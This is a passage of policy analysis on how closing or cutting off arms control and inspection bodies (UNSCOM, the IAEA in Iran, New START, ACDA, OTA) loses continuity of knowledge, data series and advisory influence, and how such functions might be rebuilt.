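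This is roughly what one would expect from a government that feared an invasion but did not trust the inspectors. The threat of force can get inspectors into a site, and everyone can see whether they were let in, but it is much harder to force a frank answer. The unanswered questions are an imperfect measure of distrust, though, because Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons and may have been unable to document what it had done with all of them.

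The redesign may still have helped. The bombing of December 1998 had not been enough to get UNSCOM back into Iraq. But in 2002 Iraq faced a possible full invasion, a far greater threat than a few days of air strikes, and the Council was more united. We can't separate these effects without knowing whether Iraq would have admitted UNSCOM with an army at its border, or UNMOVIC without one.

UNMOVIC's new rules may have mattered more to the Council than to Iraq. France, Russia and China had abstained when the Council created UNMOVIC in 1999, but in 2002 they voted to send it to Iraq. They had other reasons, including the hope of avoiding a war, but they probably found it easier to support an inspectorate that Iraq could not plausibly accuse of working for Washington.

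Abolition can allow a fresh start when the foreign counterpart distrusts the agency itself. Iraq had little trust left in UNSCOM, and a successor took over its mandate and files at once. However, closing a commission like the one in Geneva in the late 1970s would have lost the benefit of years of candid dealings, and the two governments would have needed perhaps two or three years to get back to the same point. If either government no longer wanted an agreement, new commissioners could have met for much longer without reaching it.

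When UNMOVIC closed in 2007, it had standing arrangements with 11 laboratories around the world and contacts in the governments that had given it intelligence, but no successor to take them over. A new inspectorate would have to ask those governments for intelligence before it had shown that it could keep it secret.

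## Long data series and continuous monitoring

A new inspectorate in Iraq would also have missed everything that happened there after the old one left. It could have inspected a factory on arrival, but it couldn't have watched what the factory made in the meantime. When an agency closes, it stops making observations, and the damage depends largely on whether anyone can still make them later.

### Observations that can wait

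Some evidence lasts for years. A researcher in 2027 can usually find a copy of a defence budget that a government published in 2015 and add the figures to a table. Satellite companies keep their old images, so an analyst can work out roughly when a country dug a new missile silo even if nobody was looking for it at the time. Closing the office that did this work delays it, but catching up mostly takes labour.

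Other evidence disappears within weeks. Suppose a workshop makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Once last month's parts have been trucked away, the workshop looks the same whether it made five or fifty. A camera inside would have recorded them, but a satellite image of the roof shows little more than whether the building was in use.

Inspectors try to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what a site holds and makes. The record starts from a baseline, a stock they have counted themselves. After that they need only track what comes in and goes out. If the record breaks, they have to establish a new baseline, as UNMOVIC did in Iraq in 2002.

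A data series, which measures the same thing by the same method over many years, can also break even if no year is missing. Suppose an office estimates the world's arms trade at $100 billion in its last year, and its successor, using another method, reports $120 billion for the next. The trade may have grown by a fifth, or the new method may count more. If the new method had also been applied to the earlier year and had given $115 billion, the comparison would show that it counts about 15 percent more and that the trade grew by only about 4 percent (120/115 ≈ 1.04). Several years of overlap are better than one because they show whether the difference between the methods stays the same. Test scores for AI models also need such an overlap when a laboratory replaces an old test.

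A sudden closure usually rules out any overlap between the old and new measurements, because the old office stops measuring before the new one starts. The successor can still create an overlap by applying its method to past years, but only if the evidence for those years has survived.

### A gap of twelve months

A simple example shows what happens when it hasn't. Inspectors count 200 parts at a plant that can make between 0 and 50 a month, and then they lose access. If nobody uses up or breaks any parts, the stock *S* after *n* months is somewhere in the range

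$$200 \le S(n) \le 200 + 50n$$

After twelve months the plant may have made nothing or 600 parts, so the stock is uncertain by 600. The inspectors then return and watch the plant make exactly 30 parts a month for another year:

| | Lowest possible stock | Highest possible stock | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last count | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| After 12 months without monitoring | 200 | 800 | 600 |
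| After 12 more months with monitoring | 560 | 1,160 | 600 |

The second year of monitoring adds 360 parts to both ends of the range, so the uncertainty stays at 600. It would still be 600 after ten years of perfect monitoring, because restoring the ability to monitor does not recover the data from the year that was missed.

To narrow the range, the inspectors need evidence about the missing year itself. If they find 350 parts in the storeroom when they return, the lowest possible stock rises from 200 to 350. If a supplier's records show that the plant received enough material for only 400 new parts, the highest falls from 800 to 600. Together, these findings narrow the range from 600 parts to 250. A worker might also tell them about a second storeroom, which helps if they can inspect it.

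All of this evidence can mislead. The storeroom count is only a minimum, because the plant may have hidden parts elsewhere. The supplier's records give a maximum only if there was no second supplier, and even the limit of 50 parts a month holds only if the inspectors know about every workshop.

### How UNSCOM reconstructed the past

UNSCOM faced this problem with the weapons that Iraq secretly destroyed in the summer of 1991, since Iraq claimed to have no documents proving the destruction. According to Scott Ritter, a former UNSCOM inspector, the commission confirmed that Iraq had destroyed large quantities but could not confirm that it had destroyed everything (*The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*, 2000).

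UNSCOM needed both purchasing evidence and an insider to uncover Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq denied having one until June 1995, when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence that it had bought huge amounts of growth media, the nutrients in which microbes multiply, and there was no other explanation for the purchases. Iraq admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents only after Hussein Kamal, the former head of its weapons programmes, defected later that year.

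Counting worked better for chemical shells. Iraq declared 13,500 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 12,747. Iraq said bombing during the 1991 war had destroyed the other 753 at two storage sites. Inspectors found no remains of destroyed shells at the main site, but they found four intact ones on the ground, containing mustard agent that was still 94 to 97 percent pure. That left 749 shells unexplained, about 6 percent of the original stock, and UNSCOM still made finding them a priority.

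Missing records become less dangerous if whatever a plant may have made during the gap goes bad. Iraq refused to say how it had used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, so UNSCOM could not account for its production in those years. An internal UNSCOM paper concluded that this no longer mattered for disarmament, because the agent Iraq made in the mid-1980s was of such poor quality that no usable weapons could remain.

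Ritter argued that the Security Council had made a mistake by demanding an account of every last weapon, and that it should instead ask whether Iraq could still make or use such weapons in any quantity. From 1994 to 1998 UNSCOM had monitored Iraq's factories and laboratories closely enough to answer that. On this view, inspectors can accept gaps in what they know about old weapons if they can monitor current activity well.

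The argument has held up well for Iraq, where the search after the 2003 invasion found no significant stockpiles. But it depends on continued monitoring, as Ritter said, and inspectors had been out of the country for 18 months when he wrote. It is also weaker where the missing items are useful on their own, because a few hundred hidden centrifuges could go on enriching uranium, whereas a few hundred old artillery shells would have had little military value.

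### Iran's centrifuges and the sealed cameras

The best-documented loss of continuity of knowledge, in Iran, did not involve abolishing an agency. The IAEA kept its mandate, budget and inspectors, but Iran withdrew the inspectors' access. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme and much closer monitoring than the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying from May 2019.

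On 15 February 2021, Iran gave notice that it would end the extra monitoring eight days later. According to the IAEA's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), its director general, Rafael Grossi, had already warned Iran that the agency might not be able to recover the knowledge it needed to resume its role later. He then flew to Tehran and negotiated a stopgap under which the agency's cameras and instruments would keep running and the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the agreement, inspectors could review the recordings and fill the gap in their knowledge.

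So the missing observations were still recoverable for a while. But in June 2021 an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the cameras and destroyed recordings. Iran let the agency install new cameras in December, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2022), a research group in Washington, dated the end of the gap to January 2022. The agency couldn't be certain that the workshop had made nothing in the meantime. According to the International Crisis Group, Grossi told the agency's board in 2021 that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had been declining and had recently fallen further.

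On 8 June 2022 Iran demanded that the IAEA remove its monitoring equipment. Within three days inspectors had removed 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor and a flow meter at a heavy water plant. The IAEA's June 2022 update gave three to four weeks as the limit for repairing the damage. If the equipment was back by then, the agency might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings. After that, it would need much stricter measures.

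Five months later the equipment was still in storage. According to the IAEA's November 2022 report, a repair would now require inspectors to establish that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate and compare them with what Iran declared. Iran would have to hand over all related records, which the agency would have to check through further inspections. Even then, the agency would struggle to confirm Iran's figures for the months without cameras. It could eventually establish a new baseline, but it could not rule out that Iran's activities had changed significantly while the cameras were gone.

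By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it "will not be possible to restore" continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, two of their main components, heavy water, and uranium ore concentrate (the raw material for enrichment). In 2022, the agency had still described the same task as a considerable challenge.

Heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country make plutonium, shows how much uncertainty a gap in monitoring can leave. On 15 February 2021 the agency verified that Iran had a stock of 131.4 tonnes. Iran had declared that its plant could make at most 20 tonnes a year, so the plant could have added up to about 87 tonnes in the four years and four months before air strikes damaged it in June 2025. Iran could also have used or exported an unknown amount. The agency could tell from satellite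 images that the plant had closed for maintenance in the summer of 2022, which narrows the range slightly. But the upper limit depends on Iran's declaration, and the plant made 7 tonnes in the last quarter that inspectors monitored. At that rate it would make more than 20 tonnes a year unless it stood idle for part of the year.

### The uranium stockpile after June 2025

Iran's enriched uranium remained under inspection for much longer, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself requires it. Inspectors were at the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz on 10 and 11 June 2025. Two days later Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

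The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, close to the level needed for a bomb, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. Grossi has said this material could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

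The agency now says it has lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium too, but it has not called this loss permanent and says Iran must urgently help to resolve it. The difference makes sense because inspectors had measured almost all the most dangerous material shortly before the gap began. If Iran showed them the material, they could weigh it and compare the result with a known figure, whereas they would have no recent count of centrifuges to compare with. The uranium record would still be imperfect if some of the material was buried under rubble or if Iran had enriched more in the meantime.

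Inspections partly resumed in the autumn of 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, and inspectors returned to several sites that the bombing had not damaged. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the United Nations reimposed sanctions. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched new attacks, and inspections stopped again. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by June 2026 the agency could not give the size, composition or location of the stockpile, or say how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors had just visited the nuclear power plant at Bushehr, the only declared site they had been able to enter since the new attacks.

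In the meantime the agency relied on satellite images, which showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images also showed activity at the bombed plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not confirm its nature or purpose without going there, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. An archive of these images may later help inspectors work out when vehicles arrived, though probably not what they carried.

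The position had hardly changed by late 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* says Grossi reported on 13 November that the agency had been without continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium for more than a year and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* says inspectors had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published the text of Grossi's report, correctly pointed out that being unable to rule out a diversion doesn't prove that one took place. The gap is so damaging because it leaves the agency unable to either accuse Iran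 or clear it.

Iran told the IAEA that talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board, but Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*.

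Throughout this time the agency had the staff and money that a closed body would have needed to rebuild first. In September 2025 it had 122 inspectors designated for Iran and funding pledged for the following months, and Grossi said in November 2026 that the inspectors could resume work at short notice. With staff and money in place, inspections could restart quickly, but the agency could not recover observations that nobody had made.

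### Inspections under New START

The United States and Russia also lost information about each other's nuclear forces without an agency closing, though more gradually. New START, their 2010 treaty, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Every six months they exchanged data on their missiles, bombers and launchers, and they notified each other when a missile moved or changed status. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads to check the number the host had declared.

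The United States and Russia paused inspections under the New START treaty in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They kept exchanging data and notifications but could no longer check each other's figures on site. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, though Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. Russia then stopped supplying data and most notifications, and the United States withheld its own in return. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, almost six years after the last inspection.

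Much of what the treaty covered, including missile silos, submarines and bomber bases, is still visible from space, and both countries have archives of images from before and after the suspension. But satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In January 2025, the State Department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, and that it could not determine whether Russia had complied throughout the year. No later inspection can settle that, since a warhead that was on a missile in 2024 may be in storage now.

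Missile production is a closer parallel to the Iranian workshops. Under the earlier START treaty, American inspectors watched the gate of Russia's missile factory at Votkinsk until December 2009. New START instead required Russia to notify the United States before a new missile left the factory, so when the notices stopped, the United States also lost its direct count of new missiles.

A future treaty could still restore much of this knowledge fairly quickly. Inspectors could again count the warheads on deployed missiles without needing to know what those missiles had carried during the gap. They would have more trouble accounting for spare missiles, which Russia could have made and stored in that time. The loss is therefore smaller than in Iran for weapons that have to sit in a known silo or submarine, but closer to the loss in Iran for items that fit in a warehouse.

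### ACDA's arms tables after 1999

By contrast, ACDA's own long series, *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* (WMEAT), continued for more than 22 years after the agency was abolished. Its tables compared countries' military spending, armed forces and arms trade. The US government had published WMEAT since the 1960s, and in 1994 Congress required an annual edition.

When the State Department absorbed ACDA, it took over the series along with the staff. FDLP's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers (annual)* (2000), a catalogue record for government libraries, lists the Bureau of Arms Control as the new publisher, while a State Department notice names the Bureau of Verification and Compliance, which had a WMEAT staff. The series continued, but new editions became irregular. *WMEAT 1999 - 2000*, the 28th edition and only the second from the State Department, came out in February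 2003 with figures up to 1999. The 38th came out in December 2021. That is ten editions in almost nineteen years, although the law still required one every year.

The late editions did less harm than they might have because each covered eleven years. The 37th covered 2007 to 2017, according to the State Department's *Department of State Announces Publication of 37th edition* (2020), and the 38th covered 2009 to 2019. A new edition could therefore fill in years that the department had missed, and readers could compare the nine years that appeared in both. This was possible because budget and trade records can be collected years later, whereas a centrifuge workshop's output has to be monitored as it happens.

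The State Department stopped publishing its report on military expenditures and arms transfers after the 38th edition. According to *State Department Stops Publishing Military Expenditures, Arms Transfer Report*, the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022 repealed the 1994 requirement to publish it. The department's *Department of State Announces Publication of 38th and Final Edition* (2022) followed in August. Congress had not prohibited the report, so the department could have continued it voluntarily.

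Congress's reasons are unclear, as *Where are our weapons going?* (Responsible Statecraft, 2022) complained. The article treated the decision as a serious loss of transparency. Cohen and Allen, in *Ukraine arms transfers still tracked after US State Dept. kills report*, were less alarmed, because the State Department's WMEAT report had given an overview of data that people could find elsewhere. They are probably right about most of the figures. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, an independent body, also publishes long series on military spending and arms transfers. Its transfer figures measure the volume of weapons delivered instead of the money paid, so researchers can't simply add them to the end of WMEAT's. But the two series overlapped for decades, which gives researchers plenty of data for working out how they differ. WMEAT's estimates for secretive governments may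 be harder to replace, if its compilers drew on information that outsiders don't have.

The department could also revive WMEAT. A new edition with figures up to 2025, in the same eleven-year format, would start in 2015 and share five years with the last edition. The overlap would shrink by a year for each year of delay, and an edition ending in 2030 would have none. Even then, the compilers could add earlier years if they could still find the budgets and trade records.

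## A standing seat in policy debates

Data and experts affect a decision only if somebody brings them to the meeting where officials make it. ACDA had a recognised right to take part in such meetings. Its negotiators knew the merger would end the agency, so they tried to move that right into the State Department along with the staff.

### What a seat consists of

In Washington, decisions on arms control go through the National Security Council (NSC), where the President meets senior officials such as the secretaries of state and defense. Few questions reach that meeting. Officials from the interested departments usually discuss a question first in a working group. If they can't settle it, they pass it to a committee of deputies and then to the Principals Committee, made up of the department heads. If everyone agrees along the way, the President may hear only the agreed answer.

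A standing seat therefore requires more than the right to attend these meetings. An office also needs a right to dissent, so that its objection alone can send a question up to the President. It needs a way to put questions on the agenda, or it can only react to what others propose. And it needs staff to prepare its case, because the other departments will bring their own studies.

*Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler, 2001) records a discussion among former officials that shows how much the agenda can matter. Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon under President Johnson and on the NSC staff under President Nixon, recalled that around 1968 the Secretary of State wrote to the Secretary of Defense suggesting a ban on biological weapons. The Secretary of Defense asked the military chiefs, who passed the letter to the army, which passed it to the people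 running the biological weapons programme. They rejected any limits. Nobody higher up wanted to fight the army over it, so the idea went no further.

In 1969 the White House asked instead for a list of options, with the arguments for and against each. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs now had to defend the weapons to the President in person. He conceded that the armed forces could do without them, and Nixon gave them up. The President had also changed by then, but Halperin thought the procedure had made much of the difference.

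### The terms of the merger

In December 1996, the White House told John Holum, ACDA's director, that the agency could not stay independent. He asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and according to Graham, all favoured negotiating. They had some leverage because the paper setting out the President's options would still include an independent ACDA, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wanted to bring him a recommendation that everyone supported. They took their opening position from a 1961 Senate bill that would have put an independent arms control agency inside the State Department.

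The department's negotiators resisted letting an under secretary go to the President when he disagreed with the Secretary. Holum raised it with Albright in the car on the way to a Principals Committee meeting. He told her that if they could settle this last point, the merger would be friendly instead of a hostile takeover. At the meeting they argued for opposite positions. On the way back she told him it had worked well and they should go ahead.

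The agreement covered all four parts of the seat:

| Part of the seat | What the under secretary gained | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | Invitations to all NSC, Principals and Deputies Committee meetings on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament | The invitations rested on a directive that a later President could replace |
| Dissenting | A vote separate from the Secretary's, and a right to send the President memoranda | Memoranda went through the Secretary, who had to forward them but could add comments |
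| Setting the agenda | State Department chairs for the nonproliferation working groups, and power to have the arms control group convened | NSC staff kept the chair of the arms control group |
| Staff | Bureaus for arms control, nonproliferation and verification, and a dedicated legal adviser | ACDA did not get the separate legal office it wanted |

ACDA also wanted the under secretary to control all the department's arms control work. The European bureau refused to hand over responsibility for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, because the talks on revising it were closely tied to NATO's enlargement. The bureau kept the lead on the treaty until a review in 1999.

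When the White House announced the merger in April 1997, it promised that ACDA's "unique advocacy role will be preserved", according to the text published by the Acronym Institute. ACDA asked for the terms in a presidential directive, and the White House asked why the announcement wasn't enough. ACDA replied that the arrangement should outlast the Clinton administration. The President had already approved the terms, but the argument continued until 23 June 1998, 14 months after the announcement, when Presidential Decision Directive 65 set out the invitations and the rules for the working groups.

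Meanwhile, Congress was removing the seat's older legal basis. ACDA's founding act had called for a central arms control organisation with "such a position within the Government" that it could advise the President and other senior officials. The 1998 merger law deleted that paragraph, according to the notes to the US Code on govinfo. The reorganisation plan under the new law described a "unique role" for the under secretary, but this meant special privileges for one official in place of an agency whose position was set by statute.

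Mendelsohn reported in 1997 that no other official at that level had such a right of access to the President. Critics already doubted that an under secretary could keep it for long.

### How the rights lapsed

In March 2000, almost a year after the merger, Holum was still waiting for the Senate to confirm him as under secretary and was doing the job as a senior adviser. He thought the new procedures might have survived if the department had had more than 20 months to get used to them before President George W. Bush took office.

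The rights still existed on paper well into Bush's presidency. According to the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, a web page from October 2004, John Bolton attended NSC meetings on the subject "at the direction of the President". He could also write to the President through the Secretary, and he led the government's work on nonproliferation policy. The wording about attendance was weaker than in the passage of Directive 65 that Graham quotes, under which the under secretary "shall be invited". The Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1998), a short summary of the directive, has a similar qualification, "at the discretion of the President". The difference probably mattered little in practice, since a President can exclude people from his meetings regardless of an old directive.

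Bolton's tenure exposed a bigger weakness. The right to dissent was supposed to help an under secretary who wanted arms control treaties when the Secretary of State did not. Bolton disliked such treaties, so he had no reason to use the right that way. His access to the President may have been as good as any ACDA director's, but it didn't help staff who disagreed with him.

When the department planned to merge its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005, Holum warned in an article for the Arms Control Association that nonproliferation would lose an assistant secretary who worked on nothing else and regularly saw the Secretary and deputy secretary. He and Albright wrote to the committee leaders in Congress, asking that any such change go through legislation. The department merged the bureaus without legislation. Graham told the Senate in 2008 that the administration had shown no interest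 in a separate NSC seat for the under secretary, and he asked Congress to restore the bureaus' leadership of the working groups.

President Obama was much friendlier to arms control, but he appointed a nonproliferation coordinator in the White House instead of restoring the seat. Holum thought one adviser could not do the same job, because an adviser cannot direct a department's staff or budget. President Eisenhower had tried something similar in the 1950s with Harold Stassen, who clashed with the State Department. In 2013 Ratz concluded that the top arms control official could hardly ever tell the President or the NSC anything that contradicted the Secretary of State.

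No President or Congress seems to have formally abolished the under secretary's rights. One official did not want to use them, the Secretaries who followed did not insist on them, and Congress never enforced the plan it had approved, so the loss is hard to date. The invitations existed on paper for at least six years, but the system worked as its designers intended for less than two.

### Five bureaus and $9.1 billion

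In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio enlarged the group of offices under the under secretary, which the department calls the T family. DiNanno (2026), the first confirmed under secretary to run the enlarged group, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that "arms control is only one part of my portfolio." He also had bureaus for counter-terrorism and for fighting drugs and crime, and a new one for threats from technologies such as AI and from activities in space and cyberspace. His budget was $9.1 billion, nearly all of it foreign aid.

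Before the change, two of the under secretary's three bureaus worked on arms control and nonproliferation, and afterwards only one of five did. DiNanno's statement covered his bureaus, programmes and money in detail but did not mention a separate NSC seat or a right to dissent from the Secretary. He evidently did not think such rights worth mentioning in an account of how his office worked, though the omission doesn't prove he lacked access to the White House.

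Schwartz and Wier (2025) argued in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* that the new duties could give arms control more weight. Both had been deputy assistant secretaries in the department, and they thought its regional bureaus had always pushed the under secretary aside. Republican and Democratic administrations had handed important negotiations to special envoys who sometimes ignored the under secretary's experts. The under secretary also had the smallest personal staff of the department's policy under secretaries. The next smallest staff was almost 50 percent larger, and the largest was twice the size.

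They expected the added bureaus to roughly double the under secretary's staff and give the under secretary something to bargain with. If a country wanted help against drug cartels or training for its army, the under secretary could ask for stricter controls on nuclear exports in return. An official with so much to offer might also attract better diplomats. The administration made a similar case for the original merger, claiming in the State Department's *Reorganization Plan and Report* (1998) that reorganisation would put arms control "at the heart of our foreign policy". In the USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1999), even Holum suggested on the eve of the merger that ACDA might be a victim of its own success, because its work had become more central to foreign policy.

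A larger budget probably helps an under secretary win arguments inside the department, but it doesn't provide a way around a Secretary who disagrees, which was the purpose of ACDA's seat. It also brings the old conflict of interest into the under secretary's own office. An official who needs a government's help against drug traffickers may hesitate to accuse that government of breaking a weapons treaty. DiNanno's bureau for arms control and nonproliferation has to both stop the spread of nuclear weapons and help American companies sell nuclear technology. In its first six months or so, it brought one civil nuclear agreement into force and finished negotiating five more. DiNanno argued that such agreements hold the other countries to strict standards, but he also called the resulting deals lucrative.

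Schwartz and Wier made their support conditional on a bigger personal staff for the under secretary and enough money for the experts, which they thought mattered far more than whether the two bureaus merged. They wrote this a month before the layoffs of July 2025.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the India agreement

ACDA's success in pushing the Non-Proliferation Treaty past the State Department is the best evidence that the seat mattered. According to Holum, the department was siding with friendly countries that hoped to keep the option of building their own nuclear weapons. Without a separate agency, the President would probably have been given the State Department's view as the foreign policy view. Graham thinks the treaty might never have existed without ACDA.

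But Graham and Holum both worked for ACDA, and the President had other ways to hear the argument. In late 1964, Johnson appointed a group of prominent outsiders to review the spread of nuclear weapons. Raymond Garthoff, then at the State Department, helped run its staff work with officials from the NSC and other agencies, including ACDA. He told the roundtable that the review was important, though it led to no quick change. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was also unusually sympathetic to ACDA. According to Graham, Rusk supported the agency's role even though his department opposed the treaty.

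ACDA had much less influence over Johnson's plans for talks with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. Halperin said ACDA was "in and out" of the preparations and absent from the serious meetings. NSC, State Department and Pentagon officials did most of the work informally. ACDA had the same legal standing under the same President in both cases, so legal standing alone can't explain why it succeeded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

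From 2005 to 2007, after the seat had lapsed, the Bush administration negotiated the US–India nuclear agreement to sell civil nuclear technology to India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department's nonproliferation experts objected that the United States would seem to be enforcing the treaty against its enemies while excusing its friends. The department wanted closer relations with India, so it overruled them, and their objection went no further.

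Holum used this case to show what was lost with the seat, but he conceded that the agreement "almost certainly" would have gone through anyway, a concession made more credible because it weakens his argument. He thought a higher-level dissent might still have improved the terms, for instance by adding a promise by India to give up its nuclear weapons eventually. India might have refused. It is also unclear whether the old rights would have helped, since they belonged to the under secretary and the objection came from the experts. If the under secretary had favoured the deal, he would have had no objection to take to the President.

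Halperin's general view fits both cases fairly well. He thought that on the very biggest issues, the President and the heads of departments find a way to do what the President wants, whatever the formal procedure. The procedure matters more on smaller questions. If he was right, a seat would seldom stop an agreement the President is determined to have, but it could change its conditions, or the result of a smaller decision that few senior people are following.

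Schwartz and Wier describe one such decision from the Biden administration's last days. The administration took three Indian nuclear organisations off a list that restricts what American companies may sell to them, although India had not offered them for international inspection. Schwartz and Wier think a stronger under secretary might have prevented this. Both had worked on nonproliferation at the department, so they had some stake in a stronger under secretary, but Schwartz was also criticising an administration he had served in.

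In 1993, ACDA was already in decline and the government was debating whether to close it. Yet Graham says that for a long time it was the only agency in favour of extending a pause in nuclear weapons tests, and President Clinton did extend the pause that year. If Graham is right, the seat still had some value after the agency had lost much of its other strength.

### Advocacy and personal influence

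The Heritage Foundation thought in 1995 that ACDA should not have had such a role. John Tierney, who had spent twelve years at the agency, argued that arms control is only one way to protect a country, and that a government that sets up an agency to advocate it has decided in advance which solution it prefers. He pointed out that President Reagan had put military strength first and still signed major treaties. He also cited a 1992 report by the State Department's inspector general, who found no consensus among hundreds of experts on whether a separate agency was needed.

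Holum replied that other departments have causes too. The Defense Department and the armed forces tend to resist limits on American weapons, so a President who hears only from them and from diplomats may never hear the best case for a treaty. Holum also thought that disagreement improved policy. Before the Iraq war, some specialists at the State and Energy departments had disputed the CIA's view of important evidence about Iraqi weapons, and they turned out to be right. DiNanno, by contrast, complained that the old arms control and nonproliferation bureaus had often been at odds, and counted it as progress that they now worked together.

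Tierney's objection is weaker against a seat than against a veto, because ACDA could argue its case but the President still decided. The objection is stronger when the people who want a treaty also have to judge whether the other side is keeping it. Holum recognised this problem too. ACDA had kept a separate verification bureau for years, and he criticised the later State Department for often leaving one assistant secretary to decide both whether to close a deal and whether inspectors could check it.

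The Heritage Foundation did not always trust the State Department with arms control. At the start of George H. W. Bush's presidency, it warned in *The State Department and Arms Control* against a "concession-minded State Department" and wanted the White House to direct policy through the NSC staff. By 1995, Tierney was proposing to give the department ACDA's negotiating work.

Even with a seat, ACDA's director depended on personal relationships, as Graham admitted. Under Nixon, Gerard Smith formally had an excellent seat, as both ACDA's director and the chief American negotiator in the SALT I talks. But Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was also negotiating with the Soviet ambassador and kept this secret from officials outside the NSC staff.

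ACDA also lost control of the preparations to the NSC staff. Spurgeon Keeny, then one of ACDA's assistant directors, told the roundtable that he had been in charge of studies by several departments but could not make the military chiefs meet a deadline. Smith fought the change, but Keeny welcomed it because he thought the talks would go nowhere unless Nixon's own people adopted them.

Even so, it helped that others could see the text. In May 1972, Nixon and Kissinger finished the negotiations in Moscow while Smith's delegation waited in Helsinki. Garthoff, who was with the delegation, recalled that the Moscow party had tentatively accepted a limit on changes to missile silos. The limit would have accidentally stopped the United States from putting several warheads on each missile. The delegation noticed the mistake and told Kissinger through a private channel.

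A future President could reissue Directive 65 in an afternoon. Rebuilding the seat in policy debates would take longer, because other departments would have to learn to expect the under secretary's objections and stop treating them as disloyalty. Holum suspected that 20 months had been too short for that. It would probably take most of a presidential term, and the arrangement would then have to last under the next President. An independent agency is more likely to gain and keep such a seat, since its director does not work for the Secretary of State, but under Johnson and Nixon the director could still be left out of debates.

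### OTA's place in Congress

Tierney wanted to replace part of ACDA with a five-member commission that would advise the Senate on whether it could trust other countries to keep a treaty. The President's appointee would chair it, and the leaders of both parties in Congress would choose the members. OTA already had a similar link to both parties, though it worked for Congress.

OTA had no right to attend a committee's private discussions or to argue for a policy. Its influence came through the members of Congress on its board and the committees that asked for its work. Because the parties had equal numbers on the board, neither could pass anything without a vote from the other. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board could dismiss the director before the six-year term ended.

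Committee chairmen and the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. A committee's senior minority member could also request one, but only through the chairman. Because studies usually began this way, a committee had some reason to read the ones it had requested, but OTA's analysts could not simply investigate a danger that nobody in Congress had asked about.

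The arrangement did not win OTA broad support. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics complained that OTA served only a narrow group in Congress. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, who chaired the subcommittee that funded it, said colleagues kept asking him whether it was needed. OTA's supporters on the committees it had helped did not always decide its budget.

The board also depended on congressional leaders to appoint its members. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, the House did not formally appoint its six members, so the senators ran the board alone until OTA closed. The office therefore lacked half its board in the year it most needed defenders, and Congress has not appointed a board since.

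The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate could fill all twelve places in a day, even before OTA had a budget or staff. Restoring the habit of asking OTA for advice would take longer. Few people in Congress today have ever requested one of its studies, and committee chairmen can now turn elsewhere, including to GAO. A new director would have to persuade them to wait months for a report from an office they had never used.

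## What happened when closed functions were built again

Congress has never reopened OTA, and ACDA never regained its independence, so neither case shows how long a full rebuilding takes. The inspections in Iraq come closer to showing this, because UNSCOM's successor had to assemble an inspectorate and then use it. Almost four years passed there without inspections. Congress rebuilt part of OTA's work inside GAO, after about six years with nobody assigned to technology assessment.

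### UNMOVIC's first eight months

The UN Security Council founded UNMOVIC on 17 December 1999, but its chairman, Hans Blix, only started work on 1 March 2000. That day he met the remaining UNSCOM staff and discussed what had been useful and what needed changing, according to International Information Programs, a US government news service. He had 45 days to design the new organisation. He had already brought in three experts to help, including a former IAEA inspector who had worked with UNSCOM in its early days.

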